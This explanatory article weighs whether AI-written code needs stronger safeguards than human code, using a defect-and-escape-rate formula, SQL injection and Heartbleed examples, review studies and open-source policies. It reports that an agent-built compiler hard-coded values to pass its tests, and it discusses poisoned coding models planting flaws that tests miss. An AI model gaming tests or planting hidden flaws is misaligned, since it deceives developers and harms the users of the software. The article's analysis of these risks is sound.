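# Does AI-written code need stronger safeguards than human-written code?

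## The two claims in dispute

AI-written code is source code that comes mainly from a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text and code to generate more of both. The term applies whether or not a person later reviewed or edited the code. Language models now write a large and growing share of the world's software, and researchers and engineers disagree about whether their code needs stronger safeguards than human-written code. A safeguard here is anything that finds, prevents or contains defects. A defect is a fault that makes code behave differently from what its makers intended, and a vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit.

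This disagreement involves two claims. The authorship claim is that AI-written code needs stronger safeguards than human-written code. The volume claim is that quality assurance matters more as the total output of code grows, whoever writes it. In public debate, people present much of the argument for the volume claim as support for the authorship claim, though either can be true while the other is false.

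### Autocomplete, coding agents and vibe coding

The first widely used AI coding tools worked as autocomplete. A programmer typed the beginning of a line, the model suggested the rest, and the programmer accepted or rejected it. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) traces the spread of these tools to 2021, when OpenAI released a code model named Codex and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, previewed an assistant built on Codex.

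In *What is agentic engineering?*, the software developer Willison defines coding agents as agents that write and execute code in a loop until they meet a goal. The user states the goal, and the agent edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, often over many steps with little supervision.

A range of arrangements lies between these two. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into six levels according to what the AI may do without permission and what a person must still approve. At level 0, a person approves each suggestion before it enters the file. At level 2, the person approves sets of edits across the whole project. From level 3, the agent runs commands, so a mistake can affect the developer's machine or the server that builds the software. From level 4, people approve only the finished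 result, not the individual steps. At level 5, the agent starts maintenance work on its own under a policy that people have set. The levels describe how an agent is used, so the same agent may work at level 2 for one team and at level 4 for another.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for describing a program to an AI and accepting the result while you "forget that the code even exists". Its meaning has since broadened, and Jha and colleagues apply it to any development in which plain language is the main interface. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, keeps to the narrow sense and uses "agentic programming" for programmers who let a model write all their code but still review it. The narrow sense is more useful in a dispute about safeguards because it identifies code that lacks one safeguard, review by a person. AI-written code therefore ranges from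 code that has passed every check a careful team can apply to code that has passed none, and a comparison that treats it all as one group measures the effect of the checking as much as the effect of who wrote the code.

### How code reaches users

Most professional teams change software through pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to the shared codebase. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process, in which a developer makes a separate copy of the project (a branch), records changes there, opens the pull request, discusses it with reviewers and merges it into the main version. A project can require at least one approving review and passing automated checks. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains that the merge button then stays disabled until the change meets both conditions. Someone who builds an app by chatting with an AI and publishes it from the same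 window may skip all of these steps.

A small example shows what the ordinary checks catch and miss. Suppose a web page takes a customer's name and looks up the account balance in a database. The database accepts commands in a language called SQL, and the program builds its command by joining the typed name to a piece of text:

```
query = "SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + name + "'"
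```

If a visitor types `tom`, the database returns Tom's balance. If the visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`, the quotation mark after "tom" closes the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. The database now looks for every row in which the name is tom or 1 equals 1, and since 1 always equals 1, it returns everybody's balance. Security engineers call this SQL injection. OWASP, a body that publishes web security standards, recommends parameterized queries in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the name separately, so the database searches for a customer literally named `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody.

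SQL injection has an entry in the CWE, a public catalogue of types of weakness. A CVE is a publicly registered vulnerability in one product. The balance page would get a CVE only if it belonged to a product and somebody found and reported the flaw.

**Testing** runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It catches ordinary failures well, such as a page that returns the wrong column. A test that enters `tom` passes on both the flawed version and the repaired one. Testing reveals the flaw only if someone thinks to try a stray quotation mark or a tool generates hostile inputs automatically. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) points out that generated inputs may never reach some parts of a program, or may miss faults that need very specific conditions.

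**Review** means that another programmer reads the change and can in principle notice any flaw. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested how often reviewers notice this one. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, they gave 80 participants, most of them working developers, a 137-line Java change containing an SQL injection, without telling them that the study concerned security. Of the 80, 52 found it. The researchers then told the other 28 that the code contained a vulnerability, but not which type, and 13 more found it, while 15 never did. A second group of 66 reviewed a version that accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense. The root cause was again unvalidated input, but only 14 people caught it before the warning, and 45 still missed it afterwards. SQL injection is a textbook case, so the 65% detection rate probably overstates how well review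 catches less famous flaws.

Part of the explanation is that reviewers usually aren't looking for security problems. *Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, reports that the main goal of code review at Google is to keep code readable and maintainable. *SeRe* (2026) cites an earlier finding that only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, addressed security. In the experiment behind *Less is More* (2022), instructing reviewers to focus on security helped them find vulnerabilities, but also giving them a checklist didn't help further.

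**Static analysis** inspects code automatically without running it. On the balance page, it can trace the name from the web form to the database command and warn that nothing along the way makes it safe, without anyone having to think of the hostile input. But a warning is not a confirmed defect. *QASecClaw* (2026) notes that a tool may report SQL injection because user input appears near a query, even though the query is already parameterized. Static analysis can also miss faults that have no suspicious pattern to match. If the page never checks who is asking, for example, anyone can enter another customer's name and read that customer's balance, even if the query is parameterized.

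Measurements of static analysis vary a great deal. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three tools on known vulnerabilities in real Java projects. CodeQL found about 14% of them, Semgrep about 7% and SpotBugs about 15%. On other live Java projects, between 77% and 93% of the sampled warnings were false. Two general coding agents found 64% and 82% of the same known vulnerabilities. The test did not include SQL injection, which many analyzers target, so the tools might do better on the balance page.

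Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, found a much lower rate of false alarms, with only 20 of 962 static analysis warnings on a large medical-records system being wrong. Their comparison of four methods on that system is more useful. Static analysis found 823 vulnerabilities, testers improvising attacks by hand found 185, scripted manual tests found 37 and automated attack tools found 23. The improvising testers found more of the severe ones, and every method found vulnerabilities that the other three missed.

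Containment limits the damage a defect can do without fixing the defect. OWASP advises giving each program's database account only the access it needs. With a read-only account, the injection above still leaks balances, but the attacker cannot use it to change or delete them. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do, is far more demanding, and few teams use it routinely in pull requests.

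### Why the claims are independent

In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) make a version of the authorship claim. They call for regulatory frameworks "tailored explicitly to AI-generated code", with stricter oversight of high-impact systems. They argue that current security frameworks assume predictable human coders and clear accountability, not that AI code has more bugs; they think experts no longer know whether it is safer or riskier than human code. Ji and colleagues found a good deal of insecure code in their own tests of five models (all since superseded), but they want existing security practices to cover all code "regardless of authorship". A person's view of how buggy AI code is therefore doesn't determine whether they favour a special standard for it.

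A simple formula helps to keep the issues apart:

**expected harm = V × d × e × c**

Here V is the number of lines shipped, in thousands; d is the defect density (defects per thousand lines before checking); e is the escape rate (the share of defects that pass every check and reach users); and c is the average cost of an escaped defect.

In a hypothetical example, a company ships 100,000 lines of code a year with 5 defects per thousand lines, or 500 defects. One defect in ten escapes, and each of those 50 costs $1,000, so the expected harm is $50,000 a year.

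Suppose output now grows tenfold, AI writes half of it, and d, e and c are the same for both halves. Expected harm rises to $500,000. In this company the volume claim is true and the authorship claim is false, since a thousand lines of AI code do as much harm as a thousand lines of human code. If the company adds safeguards only to the AI half, and they stop every defect there from escaping, the human half still causes $250,000 of harm, five times the original total. To get back to $50,000, the company has to check the human code better too, for instance by cutting the escape rate from 10% to 1% for all code.

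In the reverse case, the authorship claim has support even though output has not grown. If output stays at 100 thousand lines, half from AI, but the AI half has 10 defects per thousand lines instead of 5, each thousand lines of AI code causes $1,000 of expected harm, compared with $500 for human code. The result would be the same with equal defect densities if reviewers overlooked faults in AI code twice as often, because e would double. The authorship claim requires the product d × e × c to be higher for AI code than for human code of the same kind.

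AI may write most of the additional code, in which case better checks on all code would apply mostly to AI-written code. This imbalance would reflect only how much code AI writes, so it does not justify checking a human-written payment system less strictly.

The volume claim also needs qualifying, because growth by itself most strongly supports safeguards whose cost does not rise with every line of code. Cutting the escape rate by one percentage point saves V × d × 0.01 × c, which in the example is $5,000 a year before the growth and $50,000 after it. A safeguard that achieved this cut for a fixed $20,000 a year, such as a better analyzer, would have lost money before the growth but would save money after it. Having a reviewer read every line is different, because ten times the code takes ten times the reading, so the balance of cost and benefit per line stays the same. Growth may also raise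 the escape rate if the same number of reviewers has to check more code.

Each of the later disputes concerns one or more of these terms:

| Term | What people disagree about |
|---|---|
| V, lines shipped | How fast output is growing, and whether growth justifies special treatment of AI code |
| d, defect density | Whether AI code contains more defects than human code written for the same task |
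| e, escape rate | Whether review, testing and proof can keep up with output, and how much they miss |
| c, cost per escaped defect | Whether a program's function and setting should decide how strictly to check it |

Public records of defects in AI code reflect d and e together, since a defect has to exist and then escape before outsiders can report it. Counts of static-analysis warnings measure d poorly because of the false alarms and misses described above. As for c, Aitel and Geer distinguish a hazard, which is a flaw that exists in the code, from a risk, which is a flaw that an attacker can reach and use. The flawed balance query is a serious risk on a public website but does almost no harm on a laptop where one analyst runs it over made-up data.

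The formula gives an average, which doesn't show how failures cluster. If 1,000 programs each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year and fail independently, about ten fail each year, and more than twenty rarely do. If they all contain the same flaw and fail together, none fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail at once in the remaining year. Expected harm is the same in both cases as long as each failure does the same harm. Estimates of V, d, e and c cannot show whether AI systems produce such shared errors, which are mistakes that recur across many programs because they have a common source.

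## The case for stronger safeguards on AI-written code

Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about programs. In his February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, he argues that AI is raising the speed and scale of software production faster than people's ability to check the results. He thinks most critical software works today because talented engineers maintain it with testing, review and experience. But those methods developed around code that people wrote at human speed, and he warns that they may not work at AI's pace.

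De Moura illustrates the new pace with two large projects. Amazon's cloud business used AI to modernize 40 million lines of COBOL, a decades-old business language, for Toyota. At Anthropic, a team of AI agents wrote a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. The agents produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for under $20,000, and the compiler could build a working copy of Linux, though nobody had proved it correct. Human programmers already make expensive mistakes. De Moura cites a 2022 estimate that poor software quality costs the US economy $2.41 trillion a year. He also cites Heartbleed, a flaw that one person introduced into a widely used encryption library and that reviewers missed for two years. He expects more such faults if far more code passes through the same checks.

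He also claims that when AI code is good enough most of the time, reviewers stop reading it carefully. Karpathy described accepting every change without reading it, though he later outlined a more cautious routine for code he cares about. In the formula above, a fall in the defect density *d* can raise the escape rate *e*. If a better model halves the number of defects, but reviewers relax and miss 20% of them instead of 10%, just as many reach users as before.

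De Moura argues that writing code by hand used to force people to design it carefully, and that AI removes that effort. He would "replace human friction with mathematical friction" by letting a model write code at any speed, provided it also proves that the code meets a specification. He works on the proof checker he recommends, so his remedy needs close scrutiny. His diagnosis doesn't depend on the remedy and can be tested separately against figures on code output and checking.

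*Secure Program Synthesis*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong by Quinn Dougherty, Max von Hippel and others, expresses a similar worry in its motto. As "Gross World LoC" rises, they would like at least some of the new code to be good. LoC stands for lines of code, and the phrase plays on gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Secure program synthesis means generating a program along with a specification of what would make it secure and a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker that doesn't use AI then confirms the proof.

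The approach suits an argument about volume because a human reviewer's work grows with every line. If the system that writes the code also writes the proof, the effort of checking each line could fall along with the effort of writing it, and people would mainly have to state what the program should do. The motto applies to human-written code too, since gross world lines of code include the lines that people write.

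### Checking as the scarce resource

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a general theory around the same concern. In its model, the cost of having AI carry out a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of having a person verify the result falls slowly or not at all, because it depends on human time and experience. As a result, a growing range of tasks are cheap for AI to do but too expensive for people to check. The paper argues that economic growth, previously limited by intelligence, is then limited by "human verification bandwidth".

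They use the same idea to explain why people first adopted chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code, whose results a person can check in seconds. When an agent works for hours on a large system, its output takes longer to check, but competition still pushes firms to use it.

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will often find it rational to deploy unverified work, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the risk. Suppose that checking a new software feature properly costs $300, and that without the check it has a 5% chance of causing $10,000 of damage. The check prevents $500 of expected damage, so it is worth doing. But if the firm would bear only $2,000 of the damage and its customers would bear the rest, the check reduces the firm's own expected loss by only $100, so the firm ships the feature unchecked.

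The paper also predicts a shortage of people able to check AI-written code. Engineers learn to judge code by writing a lot of it, and AI is taking over the routine work beginners used to learn from. It cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. If that continues, companies will have fewer experienced reviewers when they need more.

This paper is theoretical, and its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that verification will keep taking a lot of effort. It acknowledges developments that could weaken this assumption, such as tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly. It also expresses scepticism about having AI check AI, because two systems with similar training may have the same blind spots.

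Some evidence suggests that the shortage already exists in software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that code review limited how much of the productivity gain from AI agents turned into finished software. MIT Sloan, where Catalini works, says in an article on the theory that AI systems now produce more code than any individual can realistically audit, and that "often, the code ships anyway". Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, reports that an industry analyst calls the resulting backlog "verification debt".

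The remedies that Catalini and colleagues propose mostly apply to code whoever wrote it. They want liability rules that make firms pay for the damage their systems cause, and public investment in ways to check code. Such a liability rule would change the sum in the example above whether a person or a model wrote the feature. AI matters to their argument because it makes code cheap to write but leaves it expensive to check. When people wrote all the code, the cost of their time limited how much there was to check.

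### How fast output is growing

De Moura's essay put the AI-written share of new code at Google and Microsoft at 25–30%, which was already out of date for Google. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that the share was 75%, with engineers approving the code, up from 50% the previous autumn.

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), an annual report based on the site's own records, is the best recent source on activity across many companies. Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026) and EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) both give its main figures. In the table below, a commit is a saved set of changes to a project.

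| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated share of Google's new code | 50% (autumn 2025) | 75% (April 2026) | EconoTimes |
| Share of GitHub pull requests that an agent started | 17% (March 2026) | over 40% (September 2026) | EconoTimes |
| Commits on GitHub, year to 30 September | 12.9 billion (2025) | 34.3 billion (2026) | Rojas |
| Pull requests merged on GitHub, year to 30 September | 402 million (2024) | 1.3 billion (2026) | Rojas |

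Nobody has measured the AI-written share of all new code. The closest substitute is a survey by Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools. The 1,149 respondents, who wrote code or managed people who did, estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, EconoTimes reports. These estimates are self-reported and cover a year that ended before much of the growth shown in the table.

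Published totals for GitHub commits in 2025 differ by a factor of more than ten. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) counted nearly 1 billion. WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), which the UN's intellectual property agency produced with GitHub, gives close to 5 billion. The 2026 *Octoverse* gives 12.9 billion for the twelve months to September 2025. The definitions evidently differ, so growth rates are more reliable within a single series than across them. The WIPO series grew by about 19% a year from 2019 to 2025, the older *Octoverse* series by 25% in its last year, and the newest series by 166% in one year. Differences in definition could account for some of that gap, but GitHub's capacity plans also suggest a sharp acceleration. Its chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, wrote in a note (GitHub, 2026) that the company began work in October 2025 on a tenfold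 increase in capacity and had concluded by February 2026 that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. He named the rise of agents since December as the main reason.

Detected agents account for only part of the growth that GitHub records. They opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, which puts the March figure at around 18 million. That was 17% of the March total, so everyone else opened about 90 million that month, compared with up to 165 million in September. Pull requests with no detected agent may therefore have risen by as much as four-fifths in six months. Some of these probably came from agents too, since GitHub calls its count of agent activity a minimum. The rest came from people, many of whom may have used AI in ways that leave no trace on the site.

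### What lines of code can and cannot measure

None of the GitHub figures counts lines of code. A commit may change one character or ten thousand lines, and if agents commit smaller changes than people do, the number of commits will grow faster than the amount of code. Much of the code on GitHub also never reaches users, whereas *V* in the formula counts only shipped lines. Chen and Stratton's finding suggests that shipped software has grown more slowly than coding activity. A 166% rise in commits is therefore strong evidence that output has risen, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

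Counting lines directly would cause other problems. Suppose one programmer solves a task in 100 lines and another takes 300, with the same single defect in both versions. The longer program has a third of the defect density, but the two are equally dangerous. The product *V × d* is the same for both, so padding doesn't affect it. Looking only at the growth in lines would overstate the danger, while defects per line would make the wordier programmer's code seem safer. If language models tend to write longer programs than people do, both mistakes are likely when comparing AI-written code with human-written code.

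Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, nevertheless partly defends counting lines of code. He says that before coding agents, 200 lines of working, debugged code was an extremely good day for an engineer, and most days produced 50 or 60. If an agent lets the same engineer produce a thousand a day, he considers this a real improvement "as long as the code is the same quality", which for him includes being tested and maintainable.

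Anthropic's compiler shows why that condition matters. At 55 lines a day, one engineer would need about 1,800 working days, or some eight years, to write its 100,000 lines. The agents took two weeks. But *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, a blog post by a developer at the database company RavenDB, describes the compiler as a proof of concept that nobody would want to use. The programs it produces are much slower than those from the standard compiler, and the post says many of its problems lie in its basic design, so fixing individual bugs would not be enough. By Willison's test, the 100,000 lines do not represent eight years of an engineer's work.

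Willison also thinks the new limit is how much code a person can understand. He says he can produce code a hundred times faster than before but cannot keep a hundred times as much in his head, so a company still needs a team to share the work of understanding it. Although he is enthusiastic about the tools, his view is close to the economists' argument about verification.

### More code with fewer defects per line

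The argument from volume doesn't require AI code to be worse than human code. Even if AI code has fewer defects per line, a firm that uses it to ship much more code can end up with more defects reaching users. Suppose a firm ships a million lines a year with one serious defect per thousand lines, and its checks miss 10% of those defects. Of the 1,000 serious defects, 100 reach users.

The firm then adopts coding agents, which raise its output fivefold and halve the defect density. It now produces 5 million lines with half a serious defect per thousand, or 2,500 serious defects. If 10% still escape, 250 reach users. To hold that number at 100, the firm must cut the escape rate to 4% (100 / 2,500).

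In general, if output grows by a factor *g* and defect density changes by a factor *q*, the number of escaped defects changes by a factor of *g × q*. To hold that number steady, the escape rate has to be divided by the same factor. In the example, *g* is 5 and *q* is 0.5, so the escape rate has to fall by a factor of 2.5. Better code alone would be enough only if defect density fell to a fifth of its old level. If shipped code had grown as fast as GitHub's commits did last year, density would have had to fall by 62% in that year to keep the number of escaped defects steady.

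The value of better checking grows in the same proportion. Cutting the escape rate by one percentage point is worth *V × d × c* / 100. If each escaped defect costs the firm $10,000, that cut was worth $100,000 a year before the agents arrived and $250,000 a year afterwards, even though the firm's code has improved.

The escape rate *e* does not appear in that expression, so each point is worth the same whether the firm starts from 10% or 5%. But the points probably don't all cost the same. The first few may come from turning on a tool the firm already owns, and the last few from expert testers looking for faults that every tool missed.

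Someone could reasonably object that the firm need not hold total escaped defects at 100, since its customers now get five times as much software with half as many defects per thousand lines. Airlines carry far more passengers than they did in 1960, and most people judge their safety by accidents per flight. The total matters more when the people harmed get none of the benefit, as when a shop leaks the addresses of people who never wanted its new app. It also matters when the capacity to respond is fixed. A team that can repair 100 serious faults a year will fall further behind each year if users report 250, even if the defect rate has fallen.

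The example supports the volume claim but not the authorship claim. The agents' code is safer per line than the code it replaced, so a rule that required extra checks only for AI-written code would apply them to the safer part of a mixed codebase. Supporters of such a rule need to show that the usual safeguards work less well on AI-written code than on human code, or that its failures do more damage.

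### Reasons to treat AI-written code differently

I find the most persuasive reason in the RavenDB developer's post.

Writing code and checking it used to be almost the same task, because a person had to think about whether each line made sense as they wrote it. A colleague's review then provided a second check. When a model produces 15,000 lines after a few minutes of prompting, the first check disappears unless somebody deliberately restores it. According to the post, the value of a line of code approaches zero, but reviewed lines are as valuable as before.

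The same rule can therefore protect against mistakes in AI-written code less well than in human-written code. Suppose a project requires one approving review for every change. Suppose also that programmers catch half of their own mistakes as they write, and that reviewers catch 65% of the rest, the rate at which Braz and colleagues' participants noticed the SQL injection. Out of 100 mistakes in human-written code, 50 reach the reviewer and about 18 get through. If nobody reads the AI's code before the reviewer does, all 100 reach the reviewer and 35 get through. An extra reading of AI-written code would only restore the protection that human-written code already has. The gap narrows if the agent catches its own mistakes by running tests, and it may close if the person who wrote the prompt reads the result before submitting it. So the argument applies most strongly to vibe coding and much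 less to a careful engineer working with an agent.

Willison describes a related loss. An engineer who had an idea for an odd feature used to reject it because it would take a week to build. When AI can build it in an hour, the feature is much easier to justify, and the software gradually fills up with parts that don't fit together. The effort of writing code had been an unplanned safeguard against this.

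De Moura raises a different worry about tests, saying that Anthropic's compiler contains fixed values that are there to satisfy its test suite. As a simple example, suppose a function should add any two numbers, and its test tries 2 + 2 and 3 + 5. A program that returns 4 for the first pair and 8 for the second passes the test but is useless for everything else. Few human programmers would submit that. If models do it more often, a passing test is weaker evidence about AI-written code than about human code, and the same test suite will have a higher escape rate for AI-written code. De Moura accepts that tests with automatically generated inputs would probably catch this particular case, which suggests that better tests would address part of the concern without proof.

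He also fears sabotage. An attacker who corrupts a model's training data, or takes control of the service through which programmers reach it, could plant subtle vulnerabilities in every system the model works on. The attacker could also study a project's tests and write faults that they would miss. Doing the same through human programmers would mean corrupting many of them separately. De Moura gives no example of a coding model poisoned in this way. He relies on past attacks on the software supply chain, in which criminals tamper with a component that many programs use. Those attacks have done great damage with human-written components. The danger comes from many programs depending on one source, and a popular model is a new source of this kind.

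AI may also change how easily people can repair software. The RavenDB post compares two AI assistants, both built largely with AI. OpenClaw has about half a million lines of code and built-in connections to many messaging services. NanoClaw has about 500 lines and uses a model to add the connections each user wants, sometimes by generating new code. When researchers found a vulnerability that let a website take over OpenClaw, its developers could fix it in one place. A similar flaw in NanoClaw might be present in only some users' versions, and no single update would reliably remove it. This raises *c*, the cost of an escaped defect in the formula, because the defect survives longer.

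Newly generated code also lacks the fixes that older code has accumulated. The same post discusses vinext, a version of the web framework Next.js that Cloudflare rebuilt with AI in a week. Within days of the announcement, people found several critical vulnerabilities in it, including some that the Next.js developers had already fixed in their own code. A human team rewriting a mature product in a hurry could well make the same mistakes, so the example mainly supports checking new code more strictly than old code. It is relevant to AI because AI makes such rewrites cheap enough to be common.

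A compiler's job is to preserve the meaning of the program it translates, and a language model offers no such guarantee. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses this difference to reject a popular comparison between the two. According to that comparison, programmers once distrusted compilers and almost nobody now reads the machine instructions they produce, so people may stop reading AI-written code as well. The difference is a convincing reason to keep checking AI code, but it doesn't show that AI code needs more checking than human code, because human programmers offer no guarantee either.

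### Rules that single out AI-written code

Some open-source projects already treat AI-written code differently. In April 2024, the council of Gentoo, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, voted to forbid contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. On quality, it said that language models produce plausible but meaningless material, and that reviewers would have to spend an unfair amount of effort finding the mistakes. The council said it could reconsider if someone showed that a particular tool avoided these problems.

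In May 2024, the project behind NetBSD, a free operating system, changed its rules to presume that code from a language model is "tainted", its term for code whose licensing may be unsuitable. Developers need written approval from the core team before they add any. The project behind QEMU, which lets one kind of computer run software made for another, adopted a policy in June 2025 of declining contributions believed to contain AI-generated material. Contributors have to certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence, and the maintainers doubted that anyone could honestly do so for a model's output while the law remained unsettled.

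These policies are weaker evidence for the authorship claim than they appear. NetBSD's and QEMU's reasons are legal, and would apply equally to code from a model that never made a mistake. Only Gentoo's point about quality is about defects and the work of finding them, and it dates from when models were far less capable. The part about reviewers' effort is less outdated, since it depends on how easily people can generate contributions.

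Companies have more reason to accept AI-written code and add a check. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Amazon, after a series of outages in its retail business, had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of the causes, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. If so, the outages are not evidence that AI-written code fails more often than human-written code. Requiring a senior engineer's approval would still ensure a second informed reading, which AI-written code may otherwise lack, particularly when the person submitting it has too little experience to judge it.

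All of these rules depend on knowing which code a model wrote. A contributor can copy a function from a chat window and submit it as their own, and GitHub's count of agent activity includes only the agents it can detect. A project can ask people to disclose AI use, but the careless contributors whose code most needs the extra check may be the least likely to mention it.

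## The case for one standard whoever wrote the code

The project that develops the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, dropped its disclosure rule for AI-written code within a year of adopting it. The rule asked contributors to add a line beginning "Assisted-by" to any change that an AI tool helped them write. About 30 senior developers agreed to drop it at a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026. Kernel developer Laurent Pinchart objected that the project still needed a way to set expectations about AI. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, answered that Pinchart should then stop using compilers too and write everything in assembler, as Linux Stans reports in *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026).

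Torvalds does require that contributors "understand what they are doing", according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Several of the kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept in each part of the project, take the same position. In the mailing-list thread *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, Chehab (2026) wrote that he doesn't care which tool or process a developer uses to produce a patch (a proposed change): "All I want is a proper patch that passes my review criteria." LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported that Kees Cook opposed any ban on AI-written code as "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable".

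The case for one standard holds even if AI-written code is worse than human code, because more of it will then fail that standard and reviewers can reject it without a separate rule. But the common checks have to catch the faults that AI code contains, and one colleague's review may not be enough if nobody read the code beforehand. The Linux kernel's rules require whoever submits a change to review and understand it first. This requirement is the same for everyone, but it is harder to meet for someone who has pasted in code without reading it.

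### Heartbleed and the human baseline

Anyone who would add checks only to AI-written code is assuming that the checks on human code are already good enough. The best-known reason to doubt this is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free library that encrypts traffic for a large share of websites. People wrote, reviewed and shipped the flawed code years before language models could program.

In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a German doctoral student, wrote an addition to OpenSSL called the heartbeat, which lets two computers check that their connection is still alive. One sends a short message and a number giving its length, and the other sends the same message back. If a visitor sends "hello" and the number 5, the server replies "hello". With the names simplified, the instruction that built the reply was:

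```
memcpy(reply, message, stated_length);
```

This code copied as many bytes as the visitor asked for, starting from the beginning of the message. A visitor who sent "hello" but gave the length as 64,000 got back "hello" and the next 63,995 bytes of the server's memory. Those bytes could include other people's passwords or the private key that proves the site's identity. An attacker needed no account, could repeat the request indefinitely and left no trace in ordinary logs.

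Seggelmann had co-written the published standard for heartbeats, under which a program must discard any message whose stated length is too large. He forgot to include that check in the code. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's main developers, reviewed the change, missed the omission and accepted it on 31 December 2011. The flaw shipped in March 2012 and survived until April 2014, when Neel Mehta at Google and engineers at the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it independently. The essential repair takes one line:

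```
if (1 + 2 + stated_length + 16 > received_length) return 0;
```

The sum covers one byte for the message type, two for the stated length, the message itself and at least 16 bytes of padding. If the total is more than the server received, the server ignores the request.

The web survey company Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted sites were vulnerable. Within days of the announcement, someone used the flaw to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency. Coverity, a widely used static analyser, could not detect the flaw until its makers added a new rule. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and typically received about $2,000 a year in donations.

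Heartbleed undermines the assumption that an expert author and an expert reviewer are enough for critical code. Seggelmann knew the exact requirement and still left it out, and Henson missed the omission in review. This was not a freak event, since most of the reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment also missed an unchecked number. A stricter standard that exempted human authors would not have prevented their mistake. Heartbleed is only one case and gives no defect rate, so it is not evidence that AI-written code is as safe as human code.

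### What the code touches and who can reach it

The heartbeat change would have come near the top of any ranking by risk, because it handled input from people who had not logged in, using memory that also held the server's secrets. Its author was as well qualified as anyone, so knowing who wrote it would have given no warning.

Aitel and Geer give the opposite case, in which a web server has a flaw that looks serious, but attackers can't send data to the server because of how the network is set up. They call this a hazard but not a risk. They too would match the level of oversight to the impact, and differ from Torvalds mainly in wanting a separate framework for AI code.

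A hypothetical example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, 80 of them AI-written, and AI-written changes are twice as likely to contain a harmful defect as human-written ones. Ten of the 100 changes affect the payment system, where a harmful defect costs $100,000, compared with $500 elsewhere.

| Changes | Number | Chance of a harmful defect | Expected harm |
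|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, AI-written | 5 | 4% | $20,000 |
| Payments, human-written | 5 | 2% | $10,000 |
| Elsewhere, AI-written | 75 | 4% | $1,500 |
| Elsewhere, human-written | 15 | 2% | $150 |

The team has time to check ten changes a month thoroughly enough to find every defect. If it checks the ten payment changes, it prevents $30,000 of expected harm. If it checks ten AI-written changes picked at random, it prevents about $2,700. Choosing by authorship alone prevents less harm, even though AI code has twice the defect rate, because a defect in the payment code costs 200 times as much as one in the other part of the system.

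Authorship is still useful for choosing among changes of similar risk. If the team can check only five changes, checking five payment changes at random prevents $15,000 of harm on average, while checking the five AI-written ones prevents $20,000. The argument from risk is therefore a reason to consider authorship after risk, but not to ignore it.

### Mixed authorship and the reward for hiding it

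Sorting changes by author is harder than the table suggests. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* cover a file that an assistant drafted and a person cleaned up, a single function from a chatbot inside a larger patch, and a human-written patch with an AI-written description. Ts'o (2026), in *Quote of the week*, says that kernel developers have used neural networks since 2018 to find bug fixes worth copying into older, long-supported versions. Ts'o jokes that banning everything AI had been involved in would mean going back to the kernel in a long-retired version of Debian. Jori Koolstra asked on the mailing list whether the project would also have to label patches checked by Sashiko, an AI reviewer.

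Many kernel contributors seem not to have disclosed their use of AI. About 10% of the changes in the development of Linux 7.3 carried the tag (1,884 of 18,533). Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed at the Prague meeting that about 90% of contributors now use language models. Linux Stans reports that some had never heard of the rule and that others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit using AI.

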